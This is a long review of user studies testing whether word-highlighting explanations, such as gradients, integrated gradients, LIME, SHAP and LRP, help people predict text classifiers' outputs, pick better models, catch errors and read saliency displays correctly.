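Nguyen also weakened the gradient highlights on film reviews by replacing some of the ten highlighted words with random ones. According to percentages calculated from the published counts, people's guesses matched the classifier's output 86% of the time with no replacements, 80% with two, 76% with four, 74% with six and 65% with eight. Because predictions got steadily worse as more words were replaced, this test is more sensitive to the quality of the highlights than asking people whether they approve of them.

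The workers' wrong guesses in this experiment are especially relevant to whether people can spot a classifier that is right for the wrong reasons. The film classifier had learned to associate "quentin" and "clint" with good reviews because of the films in its training data. Word omission highlighted both names, along with words such as "hair" and "unhappy", in a review that the classifier wrongly labelled positive. Most workers guessed "negative". In another case, the classifier assigned an atheist's email to the Christianity group because of words like "thanks", "question" and "mail", which were more common in that group. Workers read the message and guessed "atheism". In both cases the highlights showed words that the classifier had used, but people could not tell which class those words counted toward. They could predict the output from the highlights when they associated the words with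 the same class as the classifier did, which is often not the case when the classifier relies on a shortcut.

Lu and colleagues showed people only the top-scoring words, so they had less chance to answer from their own reading of the text. In the full experiment, 400 crowd workers saw texts that BERT had labelled correctly and 400 saw its mistakes. The experiment compared seven attribution methods with random words, and combined the results for lists of 5 to 40 words into a score that gives more weight to success with few words. On correctly classified film reviews, simple gradients came second with 79.5, behind integrated gradients with 82.3 and just ahead of a method based on BERT's attention weights, which govern how much each word draws on the others. On news articles, simple gradients came third with 72.9, behind integrated gradients with 82.0 and attention with 76.9. Random words scored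 42.9 on film reviews and 64.1 on news articles.

Showing workers more words did not always help them recognise the label. In 31 of the 100 film reviews, they recognised it from a short list of words selected by the simple gradient method but then failed with a longer list, since a single added word can change how the others read. The number of words a tool highlights is usually an arbitrary setting, and here it affected what people concluded.

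Lu and colleagues asked workers for the text's true label rather than the model's output, and the two differ when the classifier is wrong. Shown five words from misclassified news articles, workers named the true topic for 50 articles out of 100 when integrated gradients chose the words, 29 when simple gradients did and 15 when the words were random. Lu and colleagues interpret this as favouring integrated gradients, which they think may pick out words that the model could learn to use. If the task had been to predict BERT's output, the same result would count against integrated gradients, because everybody who named the true topic would have been wrong. The ranking is therefore evidence of which methods find words that reveal a text's topic or sentiment, but much weaker evidence of which ones reveal a classifier's errors.

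### When the highlight gives away the output

The high scores so far come from experiments in which people could see the highlights while they guessed the model's output. An explanation can reveal the output without teaching anyone how the model works, a problem researchers call leakage. Hase and Bansal avoided this by explaining one set of texts and testing people on another. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, kept the explanations in view but developed a score that corrects for how much each explanation gives away the output by itself.

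In Hase and Bansal's experiment, 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics studied 16 examples of a model's behaviour, predicted its output on new inputs, studied the same examples again with explanations, and made another round of predictions. In a second test, students predicted how the output would change when the input changed. On film reviews, their accuracy averaged 62.7% before they saw any explanations. The five kinds of explanation, which included LIME but not gradients, changed this by −1.9 to +3.8 percentage points, and no change was statistically significant. The margins of error were about ten points either way, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Some students said they found it hard to remember what they had learned once the explanations were gone.

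González and colleagues think this design asks too much because people cannot learn a complex model from a few examples. They think people fall back on their own beliefs instead, so the test measures belief bias again. Training people with highlights and testing them without highlights also changes the task halfway through. These are fair criticisms of the test as a measure of whether a highlight is useful while it is visible. But a classifier is right for the right reasons only if those reasons hold up on new data, and a developer who has looked at a few dozen highlights has to judge how it will treat thousands of texts that nobody will inspect. That judgment depends on what the developer has learned from the highlights.

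Highlights do not always help people much in predicting a model's output. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) tested whether people could predict how GPT-2, an early language model, would continue a sentence when choosing between two easily confused words, such as "himself" and "herself". The model was right on half of the examples. Ten graduate students in machine learning matched its choice 61.4% of the time without highlights and 64.0% with highlights based on the product of gradient and embedding. On examples where the model was wrong, the figures were 48.3% and 49.8%. The students said these highlights were useful in 62% of cases.

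These results probably differ from Nguyen's because of what the highlighted words could reveal. "Hilarious" practically names the label "positive", and in reading comprehension the highlight can fall on the answer. But if GPT-2 has wrongly continued a sentence about Katherine with "himself", and "Katherine" is highlighted, the reader sees that the name mattered and will naturally guess "herself". The highlight shows that the model was sensitive to the name, but not which word the name favoured. Readers have to infer that direction from their own knowledge, which fails when the model departs from human judgement. Yin and Neubig left the length of the gradient out of this experiment partly because it doesn't show direction.

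### Editing reviews after the highlights have gone

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) tried to give people a better chance of learning something they could use later. They chose the same kind of task as Lai and Tan, spotting fake hotel reviews, because people have few prior beliefs about it that they could rely on instead of knowledge of the model. They used a linear classifier with 87.8% accuracy and a BERT classifier with 89.8% accuracy.

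The 173 participants, about 25 in each group, first guessed whether the model would call a review fake or genuine. They then had three minutes to edit the review so that the model became less confident in its original label, without changing what the review said about the stay. For example, they could change "My husband and I" to "We", but could not add a complaint about a rude receptionist. The model's confidence updated as they typed, so they could test a hunch immediately. In training rounds, highlights appeared during the editing. A test round without highlights followed every two training rounds, to avoid the long gap between training and testing that had troubled Hase and Bansal's students.

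None of the attribution methods made people significantly better at guessing the model's label. People who saw no highlights were right 53.1% of the time for the linear model and 57.1% for BERT, and no group that saw highlights scored above 60.5%.

Arora and colleagues did not test simple gradients on BERT, but for the linear model they highlighted words by their coefficients. The derivative of a linear model's logit with respect to a word's input value is that word's coefficient, so these participants in effect saw simple gradients in the one case where a gradient describes the model exactly. While the highlights were visible, participants' edits reversed the model's label in 36.7% of reviews, compared with 8.2% for people without highlights. In the test rounds, the figures were 16.0% and 15.0%. The model's confidence in those rounds fell by an average of 8.9 points for people who had seen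 coefficients in training and 5.9 points for those who had not. Arora and colleagues describe this difference as statistically significant, but the 95% interval in their regression table runs from −0.2 to 6.0, which includes zero.

For BERT, they compared LIME, integrated gradients and highlights based on the coefficients of a linear "student" model. They trained the student to imitate BERT's labels on about 13,700 further reviews. One group also saw the student's 20 strongest words for each label.

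| Share of reviews on which editing reversed BERT's label | Training rounds (highlights visible) | Test rounds (no highlights) |
|---|---|---|
| No highlights at any time | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Student's coefficients | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| Student's coefficients and word lists | 40.6% | 31.6% |

Integrated gradients helped people while they could see them, but almost none of the benefit remained afterwards. In the test rounds, only the group that also had the word lists did significantly better than the control group. An integrated gradients score applies to one word in one review. BERT combines words in context, so a word that raises the probability of "fake" in one review may do little in the next, and people who remember its score learn only about that review. The student model gives each word the same coefficient in every review,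 so what people remember about a word still applies to later reviews. The student agreed with BERT on about 88% of reviews, which made it an accurate enough approximation to be useful.

Simple gradients on BERT share this limitation of integrated gradients, because they too describe one text at a time. They would probably do no better in test rounds, though none of these experiments tried them. Results with the linear model suggest that even stable weights are hard to learn when they appear one review at a time. Its coefficients never changed, yet people who had seen them highlighted in 20 reviews could reverse hardly more labels than people who had seen no highlights. The word lists gathered the same sort of information from thousands of reviews, and participants used it, with roughly one in five of their edits involving a word from the lists.

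## Experiments in which people choose the better model or catch its errors

Developers have to decide which of two classifiers to release, or whether to accept a classifier's label, more often than they have to guess a classifier's next output. Several research teams have run experiments on these two decisions, using some models or predictions that are bad. These experiments come closer than Rahimi and Jain's survey to showing whether highlights help people recognise a classifier with poor reasons.

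### Two newsgroup classifiers, one with a hidden fault

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin ran the best-known early experiment of this kind in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME. They trained two support vector machines, a type of classifier common before large neural networks, to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The first was trained on the unedited messages and labelled 94.0% of the test messages correctly, but it relied partly on coincidental patterns in the data. For example, the word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those came from the atheism group.

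For the second classifier, the researchers removed many such features by hand. It scored lower than the original on the test messages, at 88.6%, but got 69.0% right on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects, compared with 57.3% for the original. Choosing by test score would therefore have meant releasing the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

Ribeiro and colleagues showed Mechanical Turk workers the two classifiers' explanations side by side and asked which classifier would do better in the real world. The workers knew a little about religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each saw six documents, with up to six important words from each classifier per document. The words came either from LIME or from a "greedy" method that deletes the most influential words until the prediction changes. Each version of the experiment had 100 participants, and people were good at picking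 the better classifier in every version. They did much better when a procedure selected documents that covered many influential words without repetition than when the documents were random.

People in this experiment did notice that a model was right for the wrong reasons, but the problem was easy to spot. "Posting" and "Host" plainly have nothing to do with God, and people could compare the faulty classifier with a cleaner one. A classifier that relied on "3 out of 10" in a film review would look much less suspicious.

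No human participant saw gradient explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues tried a gradient method only with simulated users, after adding meaningless features to the training data. A program treated these features as untrustworthy whenever an explanation displayed them, and then chose the classifier with fewer predictions that appeared to depend on them. With gradient explanations, the program chose only slightly better than at random. However, the method took its gradients from a smooth approximation of the classifier, which Ribeiro and colleagues think was probably poor. A neural network has exact gradients, so this result is weak evidence about gradient explanations for neural networks.

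### When the worse model has no obvious fault

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, made the choice harder. They used two pairs of convolutional networks, which scan a text with many small filters that each respond to a certain kind of phrase. One pair labelled Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The worse network had gone through the training data once instead of eight times, and its F1 score, a measure similar to accuracy, was 0.81, compared with 0.90 for the better network. The other pair sorted abstracts of scientific articles into computer science, mathematics and physics. The worse network in this pair had seen only narrow topics in training, such as quantum physics for the whole of physics, and its F1 score was 0.85, compared with 0.94.

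In the first of three tasks, people saw a text, the label that both networks had given it, and the three words or phrases that most supported that label in each network. They chose the network that seemed more reasonable. A confident correct choice earned 1 point and a hesitant one 0.5. Wrong choices lost the same amounts, and stating no preference scored 0. If everyone had answered confidently, an average of 0.10 would mean that 55% of the choices were correct.

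Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested nine methods, two of which picked words or phrases at random. They did not test simple gradients. The closest method was their own Grad-CAM-Text, which takes the derivative of a class's output with respect to each filter's response, drops negative values and multiplies the rest by that filter's response. It resembles the dot-product score, but it works on the phrases the network detected instead of on word embeddings, and it identifies which class a phrase supports.

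On the Amazon reviews, Grad-CAM-Text scored 0.07, the best of the nine, but random words scored 0.02 and the difference was not statistically significant. Three workers judged each review, and their agreement was barely above chance. People with degrees in relevant subjects judged the abstracts, and one method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), helped them. LRP passes the output back through the network and divides it among the words. When both networks had labelled an abstract correctly, phrases chosen by LRP scored 0.24, equivalent to 62% correct if everyone was confident. Grad-CAM-Text scored −0.04 on the same abstracts.

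The second task suggests a reason for Grad-CAM-Text's poor results. People saw only the three supporting phrases from a confident prediction by the better network, and guessed the class. On Amazon reviews, Grad-CAM-Text scored 0.65 and random phrases scored 0.12. Grad-CAM-Text scored just as well (0.66) on reviews that the network had labelled wrongly, where people earned a point for guessing the same wrong label. Evidently it can find convincing phrases for a label whether or not the label is correct. If it also did this for the worse network, people comparing two networks that agreed on the label would have seen two convincing sets of phrases and had little reason to prefer either network.

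People also responded to features of the display unrelated to the network's quality. When two explanations had similar content, they preferred the one with more highlighted pieces. Some participants said they rated a network lower because a phrase was highlighted strangely.

These results apply to small networks from before BERT became standard, and to highlighted phrases more than to single words. They are still a useful warning about the newsgroup experiment. The worse Amazon network's F1 was 9 points lower, a gap that would matter to any developer, but none of the nine methods helped ordinary readers see it.

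### Simple gradients and the middling model

González and colleagues tested whether simple gradients help people choose the better model in a second experiment, with 48 new participants. They kept the two reading-comprehension models from their forward prediction test, one good and one that followed a crude rule. They added a middling model, TinyBERT, a smaller network that learns to imitate BERT, which scored about 20 F1 points below the good model. Participants saw a question and a passage with two models' highlights side by side, in shuffled order, and used the highlighted words to judge which model was likely to perform better. Each person made 30 choices, for a total of 1,440.

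| Share of correct choices | Simple gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Good model or crude model | 89% | 95% |
| Good model or middling model | 85% | 52% |

When the alternative was the crude model, the two methods did not differ significantly. When it was the middling model, people who saw integrated gradients performed close to chance, while those who saw simple gradients still chose correctly 85% of the time. This is the most favourable result for simple gradients in any experiment on choosing a model.

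It is less clear what the participants were detecting. The highlights may have given away each model's answer, as in the forward prediction test, and people could have worked out the answer themselves and preferred the model that seemed to have found it. Suppose somebody does only this, and tosses a coin when both models are right or both are wrong. If the models answer shares a₁ and a₂ of the questions correctly, this person picks the better model with probability

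½ + (a₁ − a₂) / 2

The good model was right about 75% of the time and the crude one about 15%, so someone who only checked the answers would choose the better model 80% of the time. Most of the 89% rate of correct choices can therefore be explained without any insight into the models' reasons.

Answer-checking explains much less of the result with the middling model. If a gap of 20 F1 points means roughly 20 more correct answers per 100 questions, answer-checking alone would produce only 60% correct choices. Participants who saw simple gradients did far better, so they must have relied on something else about the highlights. The good model's gradients may have fallen on words that bear on the question, which would be a sound clue, or they may just have looked tidier.

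After each choice, participants wrote down how the worse model would fail, and González and colleagues sorted the 1,440 answers into categories. When the choice was between the good and the middling model, about half of the comments on integrated gradients complained of irrelevant highlighted words. About 15% of the comments on simple gradients made that complaint, while about half of the comments on simple gradients were generic, such as that one model was right and the other wrong. In the published examples, one person objected that the question asked for a year and no year was highlighted. Another thought that a model had marked the answer "but also too much unneeded info". None of the examples describes the crude model's rule. People were judging whether the highlights looked like those a good reader would make, and in this comparison the better model's highlights did look more like that.

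That preference would mislead them whenever a model that relied on a shortcut produced sensible-looking highlights. González and colleagues leave open whether integrated gradients were the more faithful of the two methods. If so, the words that annoyed participants may have been words the models used, and an engineer might have learned more from them.

The experiment also had only one middling model. Each of the four conditions had about 12 people, who each saw the same pair of models 30 times. If simple gradients happened to look tidier on this BERT than on this TinyBERT, participants would have kept choosing correctly, and the 360 choices in that condition would all reflect a single coincidence. Testing ten pairs of models with the same number of participants would have revealed much more about the method.

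### Meaningless explanations as a control

A placebo can show how many correct choices people would make without any real information from an explanation. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) reports an experiment with 796 Mechanical Turk workers that included one. The models estimated the price of Airbnb listings from features such as the number of bedrooms. One was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The Los Angeles model looked more accurate during development but did worse on the final test, which used New York listings. As in the newsgroup experiment, anyone choosing by development accuracy would have picked the worse model.

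Each participant made ten choices between the two models using bar charts that ranked the features by importance. For some participants, the importances were random numbers. For others, they came from the weights of a linear model trained with ridge or lasso regression, or from SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features based on what each adds to different combinations of the others.

| Share of correct choices | 19 numerical features | With 8 more features, mostly categories |
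|---|---|---|
| Random importances | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

The placebo group, who saw random importances, should have been right half the time, but they reached 60.2% with the larger set of features. Dinu and colleagues suspect that they chose by looking at each model's error on the listing, which was also on the screen, although the instructions had told them not to. Picking the model with the smaller error gave the right answer in six of the ten comparisons with the larger set and five of ten with the smaller one, almost exactly what the placebo group scored.

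With the larger set of features, SHAP added 19.5 points over a coin toss but only 9.3 over the placebo, which showed people random numbers. With the same features, people who saw the ridge model's exact weights chose worse than those who saw the placebo.

Dinu and colleagues' point about controls applies to text classifiers, but the percentages don't, because the data were tables of numbers and the models predicted prices. Without Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's random baselines, the 0.07 for Grad-CAM-Text might have looked like a small success. In González and colleagues' experiment, people could apparently tell the two models apart only by their highlights, so chance is a fair baseline. A placebo test that gave the good model random highlights would still have been useful. If people had turned against the model, that would have shown they were judging it by how its highlights looked.

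### Accepting or rejecting a single prediction

People who check individual predictions usually see one text, one label and perhaps a highlight, with no second model for comparison, and have to decide whether the label is right. In experiments on this task, accepting a correct label counts as a success even if the model reached it through a shortcut. The experiments therefore measure a narrower skill than judging reasons, though someone who can recognise bad reasons should catch at least some of the errors those reasons cause.

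In Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's third task, people guessed the true class of texts that the network had classified with less than 70% confidence. They saw the predicted label, its probability, and three pieces of evidence for the label and three against, but not the text itself. On the abstracts, with random words as the evidence, they scored 0.32 when the network was right and −0.30 when it was wrong, which means that they mostly went along with it. With evidence from Grad-CAM-Text, the scores were 0.56 and −0.45. This evidence made people follow the network more, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and their average score over all the abstracts rose only from 0.01 to 0.06.

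Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found the same pattern in much larger experiments, with 1,626 people. Participants labelled beer and book reviews as positive or negative, or answered questions from a law school admission test, with advice from a model. They could read the full text. The researchers chose examples on which the model was about as accurate as an average person. In many earlier experiments the model was much more accurate than the people, which makes it hard to tell whether an explanation improves their judgment or just persuades them to accept the model's answer.

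A little algebra shows why. Suppose a highlight makes people more willing to accept a label by a share d, equally for right and wrong labels, on a task with two classes. If the model is right on a share a of the texts, people's accuracy changes by

d × a − d × (1 − a) = d × (2a − 1)

When a classifier is 87% accurate, as in Lai and Tan's experiment with fake hotel reviews, people who accept its predictions 10 percentage points more often become 7.4 points more accurate, even if they are no better at spotting its errors. When the classifier is 50% accurate, accepting its predictions more often doesn't change their accuracy. Bansal and colleagues point out that even with help, Lai and Tan's participants were right only 74.6% of the time, well below the classifier by itself.

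Bansal and colleagues first ran a pilot on 50 beer reviews, with 50 workers in each of three groups. One group saw the model's label and its confidence. A second also saw the words that most supported the label, and a third saw words for both labels in different colours. The model was a linear classifier and the highlights came from its weights, so participants in effect saw exact simple gradients, as in Arora and colleagues' experiment with a linear model.

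The highlights did not significantly change people's overall accuracy. Highlighting only the supporting words made people slightly more accurate when the label was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The effect was weaker in the group that saw highlights for both labels. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a review that begins with praise and ends badly. A reader who sees only the praise highlighted may stop there, while highlighting the ending in a second colour gives them a reason to read on.

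The main experiments led to the same conclusion. People working with the model's advice did better than either people or the model alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their performance over showing them only the model's confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether or not it was correct. Another display explained only the predicted label when the model was confident and also showed the alternative when it was not. It did not significantly improve people's accuracy either.

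None of these groups saw highlights quite like those in Rahimi and Jain's survey. A simple gradient display that discards the sign would put the praise and the bad ending in the same colour if the classifier was sensitive to both. Highlighting the ending could encourage people to read it, or they could take the highlighting as further support for the label. No experiment on catching errors has compared the two kinds of display, so it is unknown how the choice affects people's judgments when the label is wrong. But the pilot shows that highlights can mislead people even when they describe the model accurately, so a more faithful attribution method would not by itself solve the problem.

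### Errors that a highlight can and cannot expose

Highlights may help with some errors more than others. *Harnessing Explanations to Bridge AI and Humans* (2020) credits this idea to Carton, Mei and Resnick, who studied classifiers of toxic comments. It also notes that researchers had until then struggled to show that such explanations improve people's decisions at all.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analyses a toxicity classifier with SHAP, without human participants. It reports that when the classifier flags a harmless comment, the highlights sometimes concentrate on a single trigger word, such as a swear word or a political term. One comment that the classifier wrongly flagged was a sarcastic remark about Hillary Clinton looking down on "us poor, deplorable masses". If the highlight fell on "deplorable", a moderator could see that the writer was using the word about their own side and overrule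 the classifier.

The other error is the miss, where the classifier passes an abusive comment. This may happen because no word had much effect on the output, but the tool may still highlight as many words as usual, and just as vividly. A moderator has to notice the abuse by reading, and highlights on harmless words may draw attention away from it. This argument is based on how the display works, and an experiment would need to report the two kinds of error separately to confirm it.

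### Helpful explanations and wrong answers

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, asked 136 people to judge whether a model's answers to questions about short passages were right. Each person saw eight answers. Half were wrong, but participants were not told this. One question asked what title Genghis Khan received after his death. BERT answered "founder of the Yuan dynasty", but according to the passage the title was Khagan. The highlight included the words "posthumously declared", just before the wrong answer. Because these words match the question well, the highlight could easily reassure someone who did not read the whole passage.

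Pafla and colleagues tested integrated gradients and a version of LRP adapted to networks like BERT, not simple gradients. They chose this version of LRP over gradient times input because it had done better in earlier benchmarks. Both displays showed the 15 highest-scoring words. Other groups saw words that people had highlighted, only the answer highlighted, or no highlights.

| Display | Answers judged correctly |
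|---|---|
| No highlights | 95 of 120 (79.2%) |
| Only the model's answer highlighted | 86 of 120 (71.7%) |
| Words that people had highlighted | 92 of 128 (71.9%) |
| LRP | 87 of 120 (72.5%) |
| Integrated gradients | 97 of 120 (80.8%) |

The differences between these groups were not statistically significant. Pafla and colleagues acknowledge that with about 15 people in each group, they could have missed small effects. Whether people accepted an answer depended most on whether it was right. Across all the groups, including others who saw written explanations, people accepted 95% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones.

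People rated human highlights 1.2 points more helpful on a five-point scale than highlights from integrated gradients, but they judged more answers correctly, and took longer, with integrated gradients. Pafla and colleagues suggest that people checked the passage more carefully because the integrated gradients highlights were less convincing. Participants who gave higher helpfulness ratings tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.26), as did those who trusted the model more (−0.38).

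These correlations don't show that helpful highlights caused the mistakes. Half the answers in the experiment were wrong, so somebody who accepted everything would score 50%, and trust was bound to lower people's scores. People also rated each explanation after they had judged the answer. Those who had already accepted a wrong answer would naturally find the highlight that supported it helpful, even if it had not persuaded them. The correlations do show that a developer who picks the explanation method that users rate most helpful may not get the one that best helps them catch errors.

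Pafla and colleagues noticed a similar habit in themselves. When they examined machine highlights before the experiment, they were pleased when the highlights matched the words they would have marked and frustrated when they didn't. They call this habit explanation confirmation bias.

Newer language models can write their own highlights. In *HoT* (2025), the model tags the facts from the question that its answer refers to, and the reader sees them in colour. People checked answers to arithmetic and reading problems, some with the highlights and some with the tags removed. They decided about 15 seconds faster with highlights, but they also tended to believe that a highlighted answer was right. The researchers estimate that on realistic collections the highlights would still improve people's accuracy overall, since the models are right more often than wrong. The formula for acceptance above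 gives the same result for any highlight that makes people more trusting. The model produces these highlights as part of its output, without gradients, so the experiment doesn't test whether a gradient display would do better. It does suggest that the tendency to accept highlighted answers, which Bansal and colleagues observed with a simple linear classifier, persists with much more capable systems.

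## Studies of how people read highlighted words

The experiments on choosing models and catching errors recorded what people decided, but revealed less about how they used the coloured words to decide. A reader has to take in how important each word was, according to the display, then work out why it would matter, and can make mistakes at either step. Rating experiments have measured mistakes in reading the display, and interviews give some idea of how people look for reasons.

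### Colour, word length and order

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 Mechanical Turk workers 150 short sentences from English reviews, with the words shaded in red. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to a model that judged sentiment, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very). They knew that a deeper red meant more influence. The model did not exist, and Schuff and colleagues shaded every word at random, with new shades for every worker.

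Random shades separate the reader's effect on the ratings from the model's. If the shades came from a real model, long words might get higher ratings because the model relied on them. Random shades are unrelated to word length, so any effect of length on the ratings comes from the reader.

Schuff and colleagues analysed 7,442 ratings with a regression that allowed each factor's effect to be nonlinear and accounted for some people giving higher ratings than others. They then ran two more experiments. In one, 25 German speakers gave 3,750 ratings of randomly shaded words in sentences that a model had supposedly fact-checked. In the other, 60 people rated English review sentences shaded using integrated gradients on a real sentiment classifier.

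| Did the factor significantly affect ratings? | English, random shades | German, random shades | English, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of colour | yes | yes | yes |
| Word length | yes | yes | yes |
| Colour rank within the sentence | yes | no | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no |
| How many sentences the person had already seen | yes | yes | no |
| Positive or negative sentiment of the word | yes | not tested | no |
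| Word frequency | no | no | yes |
| Position in the sentence | no | yes | no |
| Capital letters | no | yes | no |
| Grammatical role | no | yes | no |

People mostly followed the colours. In the first experiment, the F statistic, which measures how clearly the ratings depend on a factor, was 729 for depth of colour and 4.4 for the next highest factor, colour rank. F does not measure the size of an effect, but Schuff and colleagues also plot sizes as curves, on the regression's own scale instead of in points out of seven, and the curve for colour covers by far the widest range. People read the colours broadly correctly, with some distortion from the other factors. Only word length distorted their reading in all three experiments. Several other factors did so in just one, so some of those effects may come only from the particular set of sentences used.

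Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues think the rise comes from the larger patch of colour behind a longer word, but they have no firm explanation for the fall. In German, the ratings levelled off at around 15 letters instead of falling.

The effect of colour rank suggests that people compare the words in a sentence with each other instead of judging each shade on a fixed scale. One worker gave "Best" a 2 in "Best Electrician in Florence" because other words were a deeper red. This matters when a display divides each score by the total for the review, which hides whether any word had much influence. Readers who only compare shades within a sentence won't notice that this information is missing.

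The sentiment effect is the most relevant to judging a classifier's reasons. In the first experiment, strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than their shade warranted. Schuff and colleagues suggest that workers partly answered an easier question, how important the word would be if they were classifying the sentence themselves, which is a form of belief bias. Some comments show this. For example, one worker saw the full stop in "Room was amazing." marked in red, could not see why a full stop would be important, and settled on a 3.

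A reader who does this with a real classifier will play down the evidence that should cause alarm. If a model relies on a full stop, the highlight is accurate, and the worker should doubt the model instead of the highlight.

The sentiment effect did not reappear with integrated gradients, possibly because a real sentiment classifier's scores tend to fall on words like "amazing" anyway, so a reader's opinion is less likely to differ from the colour. That experiment also had fewer ratings of the ordinary display, about 3,000, because participants divided their time between three displays. The first experiment alone is not enough to firmly establish the effect.

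Word length probably did not help the random highlights in Rahimi and Jain's survey. Highlights were either on or off, so nobody had to compare shades, but a longer word would still have had a larger coloured patch. If length made any difference, random highlights that included short, common words such as "the" and "of" should have looked less important than the gradient's choices, which would have reduced agreement with the random highlights.

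### Adjusted colours and bar charts

In the integrated gradients experiment, Schuff and colleagues tested two ways to correct these distortions. Each of the 60 participants rated 50 sentences with ordinary shading, 50 with adjusted shading and 50 with bar charts.

To adjust the shading, they used the regression from the first experiment to predict how important each word would seem. They then made a word paler if people were likely to overrate it and darker if people were likely to underrate it, and repeated this until the predicted distortion had shrunk. In their three short example sentences, the procedure removed 84% to 100% of the predicted distortion.

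The adjusted colours worked less well with real readers than predicted. They removed the drift in ratings during the session, but word length still distorted the ratings, in a different way. People also rated words as more important overall than with ordinary shading, by 1.11 on the regression's scale (standard error 0.25). For comparison, writing a German word entirely in capitals raised its rating by 1.91 on that experiment's regression scale, though with a standard error of 0.96.

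In the bar chart, every word had a bar of the same width, in a separate area from the text. This almost eliminated the effect of word length, which supports the idea that the size of the coloured patch caused it. Ratings were 0.60 lower overall (standard error 0.16). The effect of rank remained, although Schuff and colleagues had expected the bars' visible top and bottom to stop people from comparing each word with its neighbours.

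Neither remedy dealt with most of the other factors. Schuff and colleagues suspect that readers' beliefs about which words matter vary too much for one correction to suit everybody. It is also easier for a designer to fix the size of a coloured patch than to change a reader's belief that punctuation is irrelevant.

### A word and its neighbours

People also read words in groups. "New York" is one name, but a tool that scores each word separately may highlight "New" strongly and "York" hardly at all. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested how this affects people's ratings of "York".

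Jacovi and colleagues used the same question and seven-point scale with 150 sentences from Wikipedia, which contains many names and set phrases. The supposed task was to decide whether a sentence stated a fact. Sixty-four people saw random shades, and another 36 saw shades based on SHAP values from BART, a language model that served as the fact-checker. The researchers counted two neighbouring words as a phrase if they formed a grammatical unit and occurred together unusually often in ordinary text.

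When words were shaded at random, readers' ratings of a word's importance shifted towards the shade of the word to its left if the two formed a phrase. For example, a deeply coloured "New" would make a moderately coloured "York" seem more important. When the words did not form a phrase, a neighbour on either side had the opposite effect, so a word seemed less important next to a darker one. Psychologists call the first effect assimilation and the second contrast.

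The evidence for particular directions is fairly weak. Depth of colour had an F of 581, while the F values for neighbour effects ranged from zero to 1.5. The effect of an unrelated word on the right only just reached significance (p = 0.049), and a word on the right within a phrase had no detectable effect. With SHAP values instead of random shades, though, it was the word on the right within a phrase that affected ratings, sometimes by assimilation and sometimes by contrast. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that this is because the SHAP values of neighbouring words depend on each other, whereas random shades do not. They describe their work as proof that such effects exist in one plausible setting, and the results are not enough to predict how a reader will interpret a particular phrase.

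They did find the effects of word length, session order, capital letters and grammatical role again in both groups. The effect of word length was therefore found in two sets of experiments, one on reviews and one on encyclopaedia text.

Phrases also cause a practical problem in sentiment classification. In a review that calls a film "not good", a faithful method may give most of its score to "good", because a small change to that word's embedding would change the output a lot. A reader who sees "good" highlighted beside a negative label may conclude that the classifier has gone wrong, or may mentally add the "not" and conclude that it handled the phrase correctly, but the highlight supports neither conclusion.

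### Finding a reason for "Chicago"

A person who has read the colours correctly and knows that a word mattered still has to work out why. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, studied words whose connection with a label puzzles people. "Problems" counts towards a positive label in product reviews because satisfied customers write that they had "no problems". The classifier was a logistic regression, a simple linear model, and the task was familiar, yet the model relied on many words that people found unintuitive.

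*Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* tested whether showing people training texts that contain a puzzling word helps them judge which sentiment the word indicates. Participants who saw these texts spent significantly longer on each question but did not make more correct judgments.

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), participants thought aloud while making decisions with a model's advice. Explanations based on important features did not improve their decisions and made them rely too much on wrong predictions, but explanations based on examples reduced this overreliance. Seeing similar cases may help someone doubt a prediction without telling them why the model uses a particular word.

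Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, studied the detection of fake hotel reviews, as Lai and Tan had. They trained logistic regression classifiers on 800 genuine and 800 fake reviews of Chicago hotels, and kept the 30 words that were among the strongest predictors in all ten rounds of training. These included "bathroom", "floor" and "street", which predicted a genuine review, and "Chicago", "luxury" and "husband", which predicted a fake one.

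In a lab session, eight people from the researchers' institution read four genuine and four fake reviews and judged whether each was genuine. They saw the classifier's label for each review, with the classifier's predictive words highlighted in the text. The researchers warned them that the classifier could be wrong. In another phase, each highlighted word came with a description of a language pattern behind it. For "Chicago", the description was that fake reviews often use general terms and prominent place or brand names. The researchers interviewed the participants afterward.

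All eight people were confused when they had only the highlighted words to go on. They tried to work out why the classifier had picked those words, but their answers were speculative and differed from person to person. When they could not find a reason, some gave up on the highlights and others settled for one they had improvised.

Qu and colleagues describe these invented reasons as often incorrect, but they also say that there is no ground truth for why a word predicts a fake review. Without it, they could still compare a participant's guess with the pattern they had identified themselves, or notice that two participants' guesses contradicted each other. The interviews are therefore good evidence that people invent reasons, but weaker evidence about how many of those reasons are false.

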